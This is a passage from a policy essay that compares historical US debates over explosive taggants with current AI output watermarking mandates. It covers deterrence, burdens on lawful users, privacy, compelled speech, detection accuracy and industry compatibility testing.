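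The lesson carries over less clearly to explosives. A metal detector responds to any gun, whereas a taggant detector finds only explosives that a lawful maker has marked. The argument therefore holds only if unmarked explosives are hard to get and the target has a checkpoint. About 80 per cent of bombings in 1977 and 1978 hit homes, vehicles and businesses, which would not have had detectors, while airports and aircraft accounted for well under 1 per cent. Identification taggants involve no checkpoint, so they can deter only people who worry about being arrested weeks or months later.

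For AI, the nearest thing to a checkpoint is an online platform that checks uploaded files for marks, and Article 50 does not require platforms to do this. Someone would also have to decide how to act on the result. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) lists the questions a marking system must settle, including who may read the mark and how to interpret its absence, and warns that a missing mark "says nothing about malicious intent".

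Detection also deters people only if getting caught has consequences. A passenger caught with a gun faced arrest, while someone who uploads a marked fake may only have the post removed. The EU code weakens deterrence further by requiring free public detectors for images, audio and video. These help honest people check what they see, but they also let a deceiver test a fake before publishing it, which no hijacker could do at the airport. The airport analogy fits a student with a deadline much better than a foreign propaganda office.

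### Replies to "criminals will not comply"

The duty to mark falls on manufacturers, so marking does not depend on criminals complying. A bomber who buys dynamite from a dealer gets the taggants whether he wants them or not. The objection that criminals will evade marking has force only if they go out of their way to get unmarked explosives. The Office of Technology Assessment found that explosives experts almost all said bombers could avoid taggants, while experts on policing and terrorism almost all said that most would not. Both groups may have been right, since a bomber who is able to avoid taggants may not bother to.

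Supporters pictured the typical bomber as someone with little skill or patience. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that vandals and experimenters committed 39 per cent of bombings, mentally disturbed people 38 per cent, terrorists 12 per cent and other criminals 11 per cent. These figures help the case less than they seem to, because police would seldom investigate a blown-up mailbox thoroughly enough to look for taggants.

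Avoiding marked explosives was also dangerous. Stealing explosives means committing another crime, buying them on the black market means trusting people who may be informants, and making them at home can be fatal. Premature explosions already accounted for about 23 per cent of bombing deaths between 1974 and 1977. Marked explosives were also hard to clean. The Aerospace Corporation, which ran the taggant research for ATF, studied an attempt to remove the chips from sticks of dynamite, and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published the study. Two sticks took about 24 hours of work, and at least a tenth of the chips stayed in. The study concluded that complete removal was "impractical short of heroic efforts". ATF conceded that gunpowder was easier to clean and was redesigning the taggant for it.

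Avoiding a watermark carries no such danger, so Hoel relies on inconvenience to deter people. Hoel argues that most students will not install a model on their own computers to rewrite an essay, and that a spammer who rewrites every message must pay for twice the computing. Hoel adds that newer watermarks can survive rewriting. SemaMark, from the Chinese company Baidu, ties its hidden pattern to a sentence's meaning, which a paraphrase mostly keeps, instead of its exact words. This helps against people who try to disguise marked text, but not against those who use an unmarked model from the start.

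Supporters of marking explosives and supporters of marking AI output both argue that a mandate can be worth having even if some people evade it. Dickerson admitted that ATF could not protect "all the millions of places" where someone might leave a bomb, but thought detection taggants would pay for themselves if they saved one airliner worth nearly $100 million. Hoel expects deceivers to find ways around any given watermark and companies to keep improving theirs, so that avoidance becomes steadily more expensive.

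## The case that marking burdens the lawful and misses the criminal

Opponents of marking agree with its supporters that bombings and fakes do harm, and that only the maker can put a mark inside the product. They object to who bears the burden. Almost everyone who buys dynamite, gunpowder or a chatbot subscription is law-abiding, so almost all of the cost, risk and suspicion falls on lawful buyers. The few people lawmakers want to catch have the most reason to find an unmarked supply, so a mandate could inconvenience millions of people without catching the criminals.

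### Explosives makers and gun owners

Three groups made this case to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs on 7 May 1979. David Gleason spoke for the Institute of Makers of Explosives, whose 13 member companies produced more than three-quarters of American commercial explosives. Charles Turner spoke for the ammunition makers' institute, and Neal Knox for the National Rifle Association (NRA). The Office of Technology Assessment summarised the opposition as four complaints: Congress was acting before anyone had finished testing taggants, adding a foreign substance might make explosives dangerous, the programme would cost a lot, and it would do little to help the police.

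Knox gave practical reasons for the NRA's opposition to taggants: "Cost to our members and potential harm to our members and their equipment." Many members loaded their own cartridges, and Knox feared that taggants would separate from the powder in the can, as gravel separates from sand, and leave some cartridges with a dangerous charge. He said the NRA would not object to a worthwhile programme that was safe for its members.

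The complaint that the law was premature had some merit. The bill's supporters replied that the Treasury could postpone the requirement for any explosive until suitable taggants existed. Gleason thought Congress should make that decision, because one of the Treasury's own bureaus was promoting the programme. A year later, the Office of Technology Assessment found that much of the necessary data did not exist. Taggants had figured in only one criminal case that went to court, although its investigators and prosecutors considered them very helpful.

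Explosives makers cared most about safety, but they also resented the terms on which they would have to buy taggants. The bill would have required them to buy taggants, 3M was the only company ready to supply them, and its conditions of sale made the buyer responsible for any injury. Senator Jacob Javits, who backed the bill, pointed out that Gleason's own company sold its explosives on much the same terms. The institute's lawyer answered that customers could choose whose explosives to buy, whereas the bill would give manufacturers no choice. This complaint seems fair, but it applies poorly to AI, because Article 50 lets each provider choose or build its own mark.

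The claim that police would gain little rests mostly on how much material would share each code. Gleason noted that one 20,000-pound lot of dynamite contains 60,000 sticks, all with the same code. The problem was worse for gunpowder, because hobbyists buy it by the pound or half-pound. Turner estimated that a single lot could reach 20,000 people across North America, and an ATF official had accepted that figure before a House subcommittee in 1978. If one of those buyers were the bomber, tracing the taggant would produce a list that also included 19,999 innocent people. Turner warned that this could lead to harassment, "intentional or not", of law-abiding dealers and shooters.

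A sensible detective would use the list to check existing suspects or find buyers who lived near the scene, not to interview all 20,000. But a bomber who used stolen explosives might not be on it. Knox cited an ATF count of nearly 60,000 pounds of high explosives stolen in the previous year, of which more than 20,000 pounds were still missing. A taggant from stolen dynamite leads police back to the owner who reported the theft, which they had already failed to solve. Glenn Murphy of the International Association of Chiefs of Police drew the opposite lesson from thefts. Investigators had traced dynamite used by the FALN, a Puerto Rican militant group, to thefts in Colorado and New Mexico, and Murphy expected taggants to make such groups easier to follow.

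Knox also argued that the sponsors had mislabelled their bill as an anti-terrorism measure. According to FBI figures, only about 11 per cent of bombings had political motives, while vandalism and personal grudges accounted for two-thirds. This supports Knox's objection to the label, but it arguably strengthens the case for taggants, because vandals and people with grudges are the bombers least likely to plan around them.

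The evidence for benefits was thin. According to Knox, ATF's consultants had based their forecast of extra arrests on guesses by five ATF agents and five police bomb experts. Police opinion varied. An investigator in Dade County, Florida, expected 20 per cent more arrests, while one in Los Angeles thought taggants might save some laboratory work but were "otherwise not too helpful". The FBI's director wrote in May 1979 that tagging would not significantly deter terrorists, who could turn to other materials, though he later endorsed it as an aid to tracing. The ammunition makers then used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain an appendix, missing from the public copies of the consultants' study, that listed ways to defeat tagging. ATF had an understandable reason to withhold the list, but the ammunition makers complained that the bureau had been disputing some of the same weaknesses before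 Congress.

The opponents were much weaker on alternatives. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, the committee's chairman, asked all three how else investigators might trace a bomb's explosives. Knox offered no substitute, Gleason doubted that anyone could do it, and Turner talked about detection taggants, which cannot be used to trace explosives. The objection that taggants would help only a little is less persuasive when the police have almost nothing else.

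By the late 1990s, some police officers also doubted the value of marking. The National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998) summarises what they told its committee. Roger Broadbent of the Virginia State Police expected taggants to provide only limited circumstantial evidence, and thought a bomb's pipe, wires and packaging more useful. He noted that the last entry in any sales record depends on the buyer giving an honest name. He also worried that lawful shooting would scatter taggants everywhere, and that exempting police ammunition would create a black market in it. But he said that most bombers in his experience bought powder off the shelf, as supporters of marking believed.

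The explosives industry's view had hardened too. *Taggants And Gun Powders* (1999), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, quotes J. Christopher Ronay, then president of the Institute of Makers of Explosives and formerly head of the FBI's explosives unit. Ronay said that in the bombings Swiss police had solved, nothing in the record showed "what role, if any, taggants played". This is a good reason to distrust large claims for the Swiss scheme, but weaker evidence that taggants were useless, since investigators can easily leave a small contribution out of a file.

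### The same objection to AI marks

Three more recent pieces make a similar case about AI. Two date from 2024, before the EU and California duties took effect, and some of their complaints are more valid today than others.

Gleichauf and Geer (2024), who both work in cybersecurity, thought marking mandates were premature, as the explosives makers had. In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, published that February, they advised against choices that would be hard to reverse. They thought nobody had said clearly enough whom the watermark was meant to stop. A mark that shows citizens a government letter is genuine serves a different purpose from one meant to catch a student using AI, and it faces different attackers.

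Gleichauf and Geer also expected watermarks to fail undetected. A secure system should reveal when someone has broken it. But if an attacker learns a provider's secret method, every watermark the provider has ever issued becomes doubtful, and outsiders may not find out. The attacker could also forge marks, and Gleichauf and Geer expected governments to try to put their enemies' watermarks on their own fabrications. An innocent provider, or a person accused of using its system, would then have to explain a mark that neither of them made. Gleichauf and Geer also asked who would run the watermarking system and who would be liable when a watermark failed.

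Anthropic and Google now watermark their models' text and OpenAI is testing the idea, according to a 2026 article by Anda Bologa for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Google compared watermarked and ordinary answers across almost 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated them equally highly. So providers can watermark text on a large scale without making the writing worse. The concerns about forgery, liability and short texts remain. Gleichauf and Geer noted that watermarks become steadily less robust below about 1,000 words, but the EU code requires them in texts of about 150 words or more.

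Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, made a broader objection for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. They argued that a label records how content was made, but the harm depends on what it says and how people use it. Readers may distrust an accurate report because a machine wrote it, and trust a misleading article because a person did. A voice impersonator can fake a politician's speech without AI. A deepfake made to humiliate someone may still do so when everyone can see the label.

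Lisinska and Castro argued that if people rely on labels to warn them about fakes, a deceiver can make a fake look genuine by removing its label. If honest publishers instead label their own work to show where it came from, removing a label does little harm, because the audience only loses some reassurance. The two therefore wanted voluntary proof of origin for all content, human or AI, along with laws against particular abuses. Deceptive campaign material, for example, would need a disclosure whatever tool had produced it.

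This is a strong argument against treating unmarked content as authentic, but a weaker one against marking, because a warning on most AI pictures still helps people who know that some lack one. Some of the paper's practical complaints are also weaker now. Lisinska and Castro objected that users needed a different detector for each company's output, and signatories to the EU code have until February 2027 to make detection easier. But unmarked AI content can still come from open models and from countries without a marking law.

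Bologa's objection would hold even if watermarks worked perfectly. A watermark shows that a language model was probably involved in a text, but not what the model did. Bologa gives the example of an analyst who is not a native English speaker and who spends a week researching a subject, builds the argument, checks the evidence and then asks a model to make the prose sound natural. The model may end up choosing every word, so the report could carry as strong a mark as one that the model generated from a one-line prompt.

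Suppose 200 students hand in essays. Twenty had a chatbot write theirs, 60 did their own work in a second language and had a chatbot smooth the English, and 120 used no AI. A flawless detector flags 80 essays, 60 of them by students who did their own work. The watermark has the same weakness as the taggant in Turner's gunpowder, because it identifies a group of mostly innocent users that includes the culprit.

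If employers, publishers or recruiters treat the mark as proof of dishonesty, the people most likely to be penalised are those who gain most from AI. Bologa cites a Carnegie Mellon study in which AI cut graduate students' average writing time by 65 per cent and improved quality, with larger gains for those using English as a second language. The British Council estimates that only about one English speaker in five is a native speaker, so many people would be penalised for needing help with English.

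Article 50 deals with part of this problem by exempting standard editing that doesn't change the meaning. But people ask the same chatbot to fix a paragraph and to write one, so a provider may find it simpler to mark everything. If a teacher bans all use of AI, any reliable mark shows a breach. Teachers who allow some help need other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student. Bologa concedes that universities have a real problem, since University of Reading researchers found that 94 per cent of fully AI-written answers submitted in real exams went undetected. Bologa also sees good reasons to mark fake recordings and photographs, which mislead people about whether an event happened.

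### The fear of a register

A taggant is useless to the police without records of who bought the explosive, so a law that requires taggants tends to require records too. American sellers already kept them for dynamite. Dealers also recorded sales of black powder in detail, but Knox said they kept no such records for smokeless powder, which most people who load their own ammunition use. The ammunition makers' institute cited an estimate of 3.5 million such people. Tagging their powder would have created new files on many gun owners.

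Fear of gun control appears only at the edges of Knox's 1979 testimony, though a Treasury official hinted that it was the NRA's real grievance. Knox denied that the NRA's concern about tagging ammunition came from "a paranoid fear of gun control", and traced it to a remark by ATF's Atley Peterson. Peterson had told a Senate subcommittee in 1977 that the directors of crime laboratories wanted tagged ammunition above all, and that success with gunpowder would make it possible. ATF replied that it did not plan to tag the powder in factory-made cartridges. Knox also asked whether the plan for quick retrieval of records meant putting them on computers, but he objected to the expense, not the surveillance. The NRA's language was much less restrained 20 years later, when NRA-ILA accused the Clinton administration of trying to turn owners of untagged powder "into criminals".

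Knox made one argument that applies to any register. In 1978 the NRA asked Congress only to exempt gunpowder, but by 1979 it opposed taggants in all explosives, and Senator David Pryor asked why. Knox answered that the programme would fail and that its failure would bring pressure to extend it. He said he had seen this happen with gun laws: "When 'X' didn't work, they wanted 5 'X'."

AI marking could follow the same path. If people avoid marks by using unmarked models, lawmakers may try to close the gap by regulating those models or by demanding marks that identify users. California has already taken a step toward the first option. In 2025, before its law's original duties had begun, it extended the law to websites that host downloadable models, but the change did nothing to identify users. The EU's code goes the other way on privacy by encouraging signatories to leave personal information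 out of their marks.

### Marks that could identify users

Gleichauf and Geer expected most watermark makers to want their marks to include the time of creation, a globally unique identifier and the text's authorship. Authorship could mean just the model, but a mark that can hold a long message could also include the user's account number. The mark would then show who wrote the text as well as that a machine was used, even if the writer had not chosen to be identified.

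A mark can expose someone without containing a name. Lisinska and Castro explain that California's hidden disclosure includes the time and a unique identifier. A stranger can't trace the identifier, but if the provider keeps a table that matches identifiers to accounts, anyone who can compel the provider to open the table can find the account holder. Taggants work the same way, because the manufacturer has to look up their colours in its sales ledger. But a taggant code covers thousands of pounds of explosive and perhaps thousands of buyers, while a unique identifier can point to one file that one customer made at a known minute.

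Such a system would help catch someone who made a fake of a candidate or a classmate. It would also expose an employee who used a chatbot to disguise their writing style in a complaint about their employer, or a dissident who made a satirical picture of a minister. Such employees and dissidents have done nothing wrong, and some need anonymity more than ordinary users do. A professional deceiver can open an account under a false name, much as Broadbent expected a bomber to give a false name at the gun shop.

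The best reply is that a mark can show that content is AI-made without identifying anyone. The detection marker in plastic explosives reveals nothing about the buyer, and a basic text watermark points only to a provider's system. Lawmakers could require such a mark and ban unique identifiers, or ban providers from linking them to accounts.

A mark that identifies nobody cannot lead police to a suspect, so lawmakers who choose one give up most of the investigative benefits that ATF claimed for taggants. For ordinary AI output this seems worthwhile, since the European Commission's right-to-know argument never depended on catching the user. But users' anonymity also depends on the rules on record-keeping, because a provider that logs conversations can trace a user whether or not the mark contains a name.

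### Compelled speech

A law that requires marking AI output can be opposed on the ground that it forces people to say something, an objection with no real counterpart in the dispute over taggants. Text and pictures are speech, unlike dynamite, and in the United States the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. A rule that makes a campaigner print "AI made this" on a leaflet dictates part of the leaflet and, if Lisinska and Castro are right about how readers react, gives readers a reason to distrust the rest.

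How serious this is depends on who has to speak. A company that puts a hidden mark in its system's output is disclosing a fact about its own product, much as a food company does when it lists ingredients. A notice that a novelist or satirist must display is more intrusive, because it interrupts the work and may ruin the joke. Most of the American proposals that Fábrega and colleagues collected were of this second kind.

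Hidden marks are easier to defend, but part of the objection remains. The user still publishes text containing a message that someone else put there, and may not know the message exists. Supporters can answer that the message is true and that the user is free to write without the system. That answer is fairly convincing for a mark that only identifies the text as AI-made, but much less so for one that identifies the user.

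The EU has relaxed its rules on visible labels where they would intrude most, in art, satire, and published text that someone has reviewed and takes responsibility for. The exception for reviewed text protects established publishers better than a lone pamphleteer, who can review the text and take responsibility personally but may have nobody else to check it.

Leaving names out of marks protects people who publish anonymously, but it doesn't help Bologa's analyst or the student writing in a second language, whose names are already on their work.

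## The case for limited marking and better detection of unmarked goods

In its 1998 report, a National Research Council committee agreed with supporters of marking explosives that it was technically feasible and could help the police, but also with opponents that some bombers would always get hold of unmarked explosives. It therefore recommended marking only a few products, spending more on detecting unmarked explosives, and preparing further marks in case bombings became more serious.

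Congress told the committee to leave out black and smokeless powders, although they were among the explosives criminals used most. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1980 that a taggant programme without these powders would be of fairly limited use, because so many pipe bombs contain them.

### The National Research Council's strategy

The National Research Council committee gave priority to detecting unmarked explosives because bombers can avoid marked ones in many ways. They can stockpile unmarked explosives while manufacturers are still changing over, buy from a country without a marking rule, get explosives from a hostile government, or make their own from common chemicals. A detector that detects only markers will miss all of these bombs, whereas one that detects the explosive itself may find them. Machines could already detect a broad range of unmarked explosives,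 and the technology was improving quickly. The committee wanted cheaper machines, more of them outside airports, and more research.

Plastic explosives were the exception, because existing detectors could hardly find them without a marker. The committee supported the 1991 convention on marking them but advised against marking other explosives for the time being. Americans used more than 5 billion pounds of commercial explosives a year, most of it very cheap. Marking it all would have been expensive and would have spread so much marker that detectors might have raised false alarms.

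The committee also wanted research on marks that the government could introduce later. One idea was to add a trace of radioactive cobalt-60 to detonators, which are difficult and dangerous to make at home. The isotope gives off two gamma rays at once, which helps a detector tell it from background radiation. Less than one curie would be enough to mark the more than 50 million detonators that American factories made each year. In tests, detection took about a minute, roughly ten times longer than a checkpoint could allow.

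The committee advised against requiring identification taggants yet, because the likely benefits did not justify the cost. It wanted researchers to develop a good taggant and keep it available. It recommended that the government require taggants in packaged cap-sensitive explosives if bombers began to use those explosives more often in serious attacks and the taggant had passed its tests.

Cap-sensitive explosives made up less than 5 per cent of American production, but they can set off bombs made mostly of other materials. Like ATF in the 1970s, the National Research Council's committee thought that a taggant in the booster used to detonate ammonium nitrate might help investigators trace a large fertiliser bomb without tagging the fertiliser itself. The committee admitted that nobody had established under what conditions investigators could recover a booster's taggants from a bomb of 1,000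 pounds or more, so a central part of the plan was untested.

Finally, the committee feared that acting too early "could stifle the development of superior methods later". Companies were proposing taggants based on DNA or molecules containing a heavy form of hydrogen, but only the 3M chip had gone through extensive testing. If the law had required the chip, factories and police laboratories would have set up their processes to use it. A better taggant would then have had to replace it, or laboratories would have had to look for both.

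The danger is real, but the plastic explosives treaty shows that lawmakers can reduce it. The treaty allows a choice of markers, and its parties have since revised the list. Czech manufacturers of the plastic explosive Semtex first used EGDN, one of the listed markers, but stopped in 1995 because they could not keep its vapour within the workplace limit. They did not need a new treaty to make this change.

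### Criteria for an acceptable taggant

The committee set seven criteria and accepted that policymakers might weight them differently according to their goals:

- **Safety:** The taggant must not make the explosive dangerously sensitive to heat, impact or friction, or poison the people who handle it.
- **Performance:** The explosive must still store, handle and detonate properly.
- **Usefulness to the police:** Bombers must find the taggant hard to remove, enough of it must survive the blast, and courts must be able to rely on it. Investigators must also be able to rule out stray taggants. Those in explosives used to mine gypsum, for example, could end up in wallboard and then in the rubble of a bombed building.
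- **Environment:** Ideally, the taggant would break down into harmless substances after a reasonable time.
- **Mined products:** It must not spoil materials such as talc and silica, whose buyers need them to be very pure.
- **Cost:** This includes the taggant, changes to the factory and record-keeping.
- **Universal applicability:** One taggant should ideally suit every type of explosive, so that laboratories need only one method.

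The committee knew of no taggant that met all seven criteria. Some of them also conflict, since a particle tough enough to survive a detonation is likely to last a long time in the soil.

The committee wanted a taggant to pass its tests before the law required it. The EU also set criteria for AI marks, but it required the marks before any single technique met the criteria.

### Finding unmarked AI content

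The committee's first recommendation, to concentrate on detecting unmarked goods, is the hardest to apply to AI. An explosive such as RDX remains the same molecule while detectors improve, but AI developers train their models to produce output that resembles human work, which tends to shrink the differences a detector relies on.

In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings Institution report, Srinivasan (2024) expected detectors of unmarked content to become less reliable for this reason. OpenAI had withdrawn its text detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Detectors of faked images and recordings were more accurate, and two companies' products were right about 95 per cent of the time. But Srinivasan thought one error in 20 would be too many for a platform that screens millions of items.

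Srinivasan concluded that watermarks were the most promising method, but expected them to catch mainly the output of popular commercial models. Watermarks would be of limited use during an election or a disaster, when a deceiver could choose an unmarked model. Srinivasan's realistic goal was to make evasion harder for all but the most sophisticated users. Srinivasan also proposed a register of watermarked models to help people find the right detector, run by an organisation like the one that coordinates internet domain names.

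This modest case for marking still gives marks a larger role than the National Research Council did. If nobody can reliably detect unmarked AI content, a government cannot rely on buying better detectors while leaving most products unmarked.

### Measuring AI content as a whole

Susser and colleagues agree with critics that watermarks are a poor way to decide whether a particular item came from AI. They suggest using watermarks to estimate how much AI content is in circulation, much as health officials test a town's wastewater to track a disease without testing each resident.

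*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) helps to show why limited marking and better detection of unmarked output could work. It tested the public version of Google's text watermark on two open-weight models, with the detector set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. At 200 tokens, the length above which the EU code requires a watermark, the detector caught only 39 per cent of marked texts. At 400 tokens it caught 56 to 59 per cent.

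Suppose that a university checks 10,000 short answers with this detector, and that it flags 860 of them, or 8.6 per cent. If *s* is the share of answers that came from the marked system, then

0.39*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*) = 0.086

which gives *s* = 0.076 / 0.38 = 0.2. About 2,000 answers came from the system, and chance would usually shift that estimate by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Yet the detector missed about 1,220 of those 2,000 answers, and about 80 of the 860 students it flagged had done nothing wrong. The university would have a good estimate of how common AI use is, but a poor list of students to accuse.

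A school could respond to AI use by changing its assessments instead of punishing individual students. Susser and colleagues point out that students would then have less reason to remove the watermark. A music service could similarly publish the share of AI songs in each genre.

The method counts only content from systems that add the mark, although Susser and colleagues think a few large providers could cover a significant share of AI content. It also needs a representative sample, which often only the platform can supply. If students paraphrased their answers, the 39 per cent in my example would fall, and the estimate would be too low unless the university knew how often they did so.

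### Signing authentic recordings

*On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) proposes concentrating on proving that real images, audio and video are authentic. A chip in each camera or microphone would sign the data as soon as the sensor produced it, using a secret key stored in the device. Anyone could then check that a recording came from real hardware. As with the voluntary proof of origin that Lisinska and Castro favoured, a deceiver would gain nothing by removing the signature.

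Kherraz also thinks governments could regulate device manufacturers more easily than every AI developer, because the manufacturers are fewer and concentrated in fewer places. Kherraz cites the precedent of Blu-ray, whose licensing body gives players their own keys and can revoke those of hacked players.

If governments required cameras to sign their images, that would still be a marking mandate, but it would apply to camera makers. Cameras already in use, among other sources, would still produce unsigned images, so for years people could infer almost nothing from a missing signature.

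Kherraz acknowledges other problems. Cameras and editing software alter almost every picture, so viewers would need an easy way to compare the published version with the signed original. A device's key could link a journalist's photographs and help a hostile government identify the journalist, so Kherraz suggests giving each device a set of keys to choose from at random. Someone could also photograph an AI image on a screen, although the camera's depth data might reveal this. Text does not come from a sensor, and Kherraz thinks research on text watermarks should continue. Because the proposal does not cover student essays or machine-written comments, it is best seen as an addition to AI marking.

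### Standards before reliance

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) make the AI proposal closest to the National Research Council's criteria in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*. They argue that without independent testing, a company can comply with the law by adding a weak watermark. They propose shared tests of how well marks survive changes such as paraphrasing and compression, outside auditors who can run those tests without learning the company's secrets, and penalties for companies that fail or refuse an audit. Their draft scorecard gives the top score on false positives only to detectors that flag fewer than one in a thousand human works.

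Their own experiment was very small. They generated five texts with Google's public watermark, and the detector recognised four of them. Another model then wrote a paraphrase and a summary of each text, and the detector recognised none of these ten new versions. The paraphrases are the more informative result, because the summaries were only two or three sentences long, too short for a text watermark to be of much use.

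Unlike the National Research Council, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday favor a mandate. They think voluntary promises are too weak and want standards that governments can enforce. They concede that such standards could slow small companies and open-source developers, and that people could still modify open models to avoid the rules.

The EU's marking duty took effect before such standards existed. In a 2026 paper, Nemecek and colleagues found no agreed test, no accredited auditor and no shared way to query different companies' detectors. Outsiders can check only some of the providers' statements. Inspection so far supports Anthropic's assurance that its watermark adds no hidden characters, but outsiders cannot check its assurance that the watermark does not identify users. Google's published method encodes no information about the user, but a provider could give each customer a different key and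 see which one matched a text. Nobody outside the company could tell, so an auditor would need to see how it manages its keys.

*Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) also notes that neither the EU's rules nor China's require anyone to test whether detection works equally well across languages and groups of people.

Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because companies have little reason to agree on them until they have to mark their output. Fábrega and colleagues suggest that policy may itself encourage standards to develop. In the EU, Article 50(7) allows the Commission to impose common rules if it finds the code of practice inadequate. I think requiring marks before standards exist is defensible if the Commission is willing to use that power and schools and courts do not treat the marks as reliable before anyone has tested them.

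### Who decides, and how quickly a mark can be ready

The National Research Council's strategy depends on someone deciding that the threat has risen. The committee described current, increased and greatly increased levels of threat but did not define them by numbers of bombings or deaths, and it said that "policymakers—not the committee" would decide. This was reasonable for a scientific committee, but it meant that opponents of taggants could always argue that the threat had not yet risen enough.

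Poor data made the question harder to settle. The FBI and ATF reported different annual figures, and neither agency had reliable statistics on where bombers got stolen explosives. The committee asked for a single national database, which would have been a sensible first step whatever Congress decided about taggants.

Watermarks are one of the better ways to measure how much AI content is circulating, so a government that waits for good measurements before requiring watermarks gives up much of its ability to get those measurements.

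A mark held in reserve is useful only if it can be introduced in time. The committee acknowledged that most responses could not be immediate, but it did not estimate how long they would take. The history of the plastic explosives treaty is a rough guide. A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in December 1988, and an international group of experts began work the following March. The treaty did not enter into force until 1998, although some countries had started marking earlier. Old stock would cause further delay. Cast boosters, which the committee considered tagging, keep almost indefinitely, so unmarked ones could remain available long after a new rule.

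The preparation also needs funding. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress the option of deferring a mandate while research continued. Congress stopped ATF's research instead, and postponing the decision produced very little progress. When the National Research Council reviewed the field in the late 1990s, the only thoroughly tested taggant was still the chip from the 1970s.

AI companies can keep a mark in reserve more easily than explosives makers, because a company that runs its own chatbot can probably switch on a finished watermark much faster than a factory can change its production line. OpenAI shelved its text watermark partly because it worried about false positives and the effect on non-native speakers. But a company cannot mark text that people have already copied elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Srinivasan warned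 in January 2024 that even waiting for a watermarking competition due to end in December 2025 might let unmarked content spread too widely to trace. Waiting is therefore reasonable for chatbots but much riskier for open-weight models.

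## Whether lawful makers can and do comply

The National Research Council's plan to hold a taggant in reserve assumed that factories could add one when the government asked. Governments have asked explosives makers to mark their products several times since the 1970s. The makers added some marks easily, found others unworkable and considered a few dangerous. AI companies have faced a similar demand since August 2026, and the large ones were well ahead of the small ones in marking their output before then.

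### The American pilot

ATF's pilot, which produced 6.4 million pounds of tagged explosives, showed that ordinary factories could put taggants into dynamite. The Aerospace Corporation ran it with four manufacturers, identified in an interim report by the National Academies as Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent. The pilot tested the whole process, from adding the taggants and keeping records to finding and reading the taggants after a blast. Miners and blasters used the tagged explosives in their normal work.

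The pilot's output was still a small part of the market. American factories made up to 250 million pounds of cap-sensitive explosives in 1995, and at that rate they would have made the pilot's whole output in little more than a week.

Aerospace and the manufacturers disagreed about how much the pilot had proved. Aerospace pointed out that the industry had designed the safety tests, and that several major firms had then been willing to sell tagged explosives through their usual distributors. The manufacturers told the Office of Technology Assessment that their workers had taken unusual care over the tagged batches and that only selected distributors had handled them. They also believed the terms of the pilot freed them from liability if a taggant caused an accident, which Aerospace disputed.

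If the manufacturers were right about the liability terms, their willingness to take part is weaker evidence that they thought the chips were safe. Liability clearly mattered to some firms. The National Research Council recorded that Westinghouse, which made the rival ceramic grain, withdrew from the pilot after a disagreement over the limits on its liability.

### Compatibility tests

An additive such as a taggant can make an explosive more sensitive, so that a knock or a spark sets it off more easily, or less stable, so that it breaks down in storage. Testers look for both problems by comparing the same explosive with and without the additive. In a drop-weight test, for example, they drop a weight from various heights onto samples of less than a tenth of a gram and estimate the height at which half of the samples react. If that height is lower for the tagged samples, the taggant has made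 the explosive more sensitive.

By early 1980 manufacturers and laboratories had run several hundred tests on taggants. None showed that the standard 3M chip made any explosive more sensitive, although harder versions of the chip did. The chip also appeared to leave dynamites, gels, slurries and emulsions as stable as before. One tagged dynamite, Power Primer, lost stability after two months at 40°C, but the test included no untagged sample for comparison. Tagged black powder passed its impact and friction tests, but nobody had yet tested its stability.

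One of the two products that reacted with the chip was Herco, a smokeless powder that Hercules sold to people who load their own cartridges. Hercules heated it with a large dose of chips and found that it broke down significantly faster than plain Herco. A Navy laboratory got the same result. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory then traced the reaction to the chip's plastic, or possibly to the catalyst that hardened it. Smokeless powders from Olin and DuPont did not react this way.

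The other was Composition B, a mixture of TNT, RDX and wax used in boosters. When Goex, an explosives maker, heated a similar mixture for 16 hours, the tagged explosive deteriorated more at 120°C than the untagged explosive did at 130°C.

In most of these tests, taggant chips made up 50 per cent of the sample by weight, a thousand times the 0.05 per cent that ATF planned to use. Explosives may be stored for years, so a reaction too slow to notice in a week could still matter. Heat and a large dose speed up the reaction enough for an instrument to measure it within hours. The large dose also allows for mistakes, such as chips building up in part of the mixing machinery.

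The drawback is that bad results are hard to interpret. Hercules had shown that the chip and the powder could react, but not that a can of tagged Herco would be dangerous in storage. The booster result was more worrying in one respect, because factories sometimes heat booster explosives to the temperature that Goex used.

By custom, an explosive that fails one critical test fails overall, however many others it passes. Aerospace thought the failures showed only that nobody had yet proved the chip safe with Herco and Composition B, and that ATF could start tagging dynamites, gels and black powder. Some manufacturers wanted 3M to redesign the chip and testers then to repeat every earlier test. The Office of Technology Assessment treated the chip as incompatible with Herco and Composition B until someone showed otherwise, and wanted more testing of the other explosives before any law required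 taggants in them. Nobody had completed a full set of tests on even one of the industry's hundreds of products.

This position seems right for a substance that people store in their homes and load into guns. But it left lawmakers with an awkward choice between waiting for a new chip, making Hercules change its powder, and exempting the products that reacted. Exempting only Herco might have distorted competition between powder makers, and exempting all smokeless powders would have left out the explosive used in about a fifth of criminal bombings.

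Olin also tested Neal Knox's fear that chips would separate from gunpowder in the can. It fired shotgun powder with 2 to 20 times the planned dose of taggant, sometimes with all the chips gathered in front of the primer. Velocity and pressure fell steadily as the dose rose. At −30°C, one of 20 shots with the largest dose ignited improperly, which could leave a shot stuck in the barrel. One shot with four times the planned dose also performed badly, although the chips were evenly mixed. The Office of Technology Assessment did not think these results were enough to presume a hazard, because misfires sometimes happen without taggants and complete separation was unrealistic. It wanted someone to measure how unevenly the chips would spread in practice.

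### The explosion in Arkansas

On 15 July 1979 an explosion and fire at Goex's factory in Camden, Arkansas, caused damage that the company put at $2 million. It began where workers were melting down scrap high explosives.

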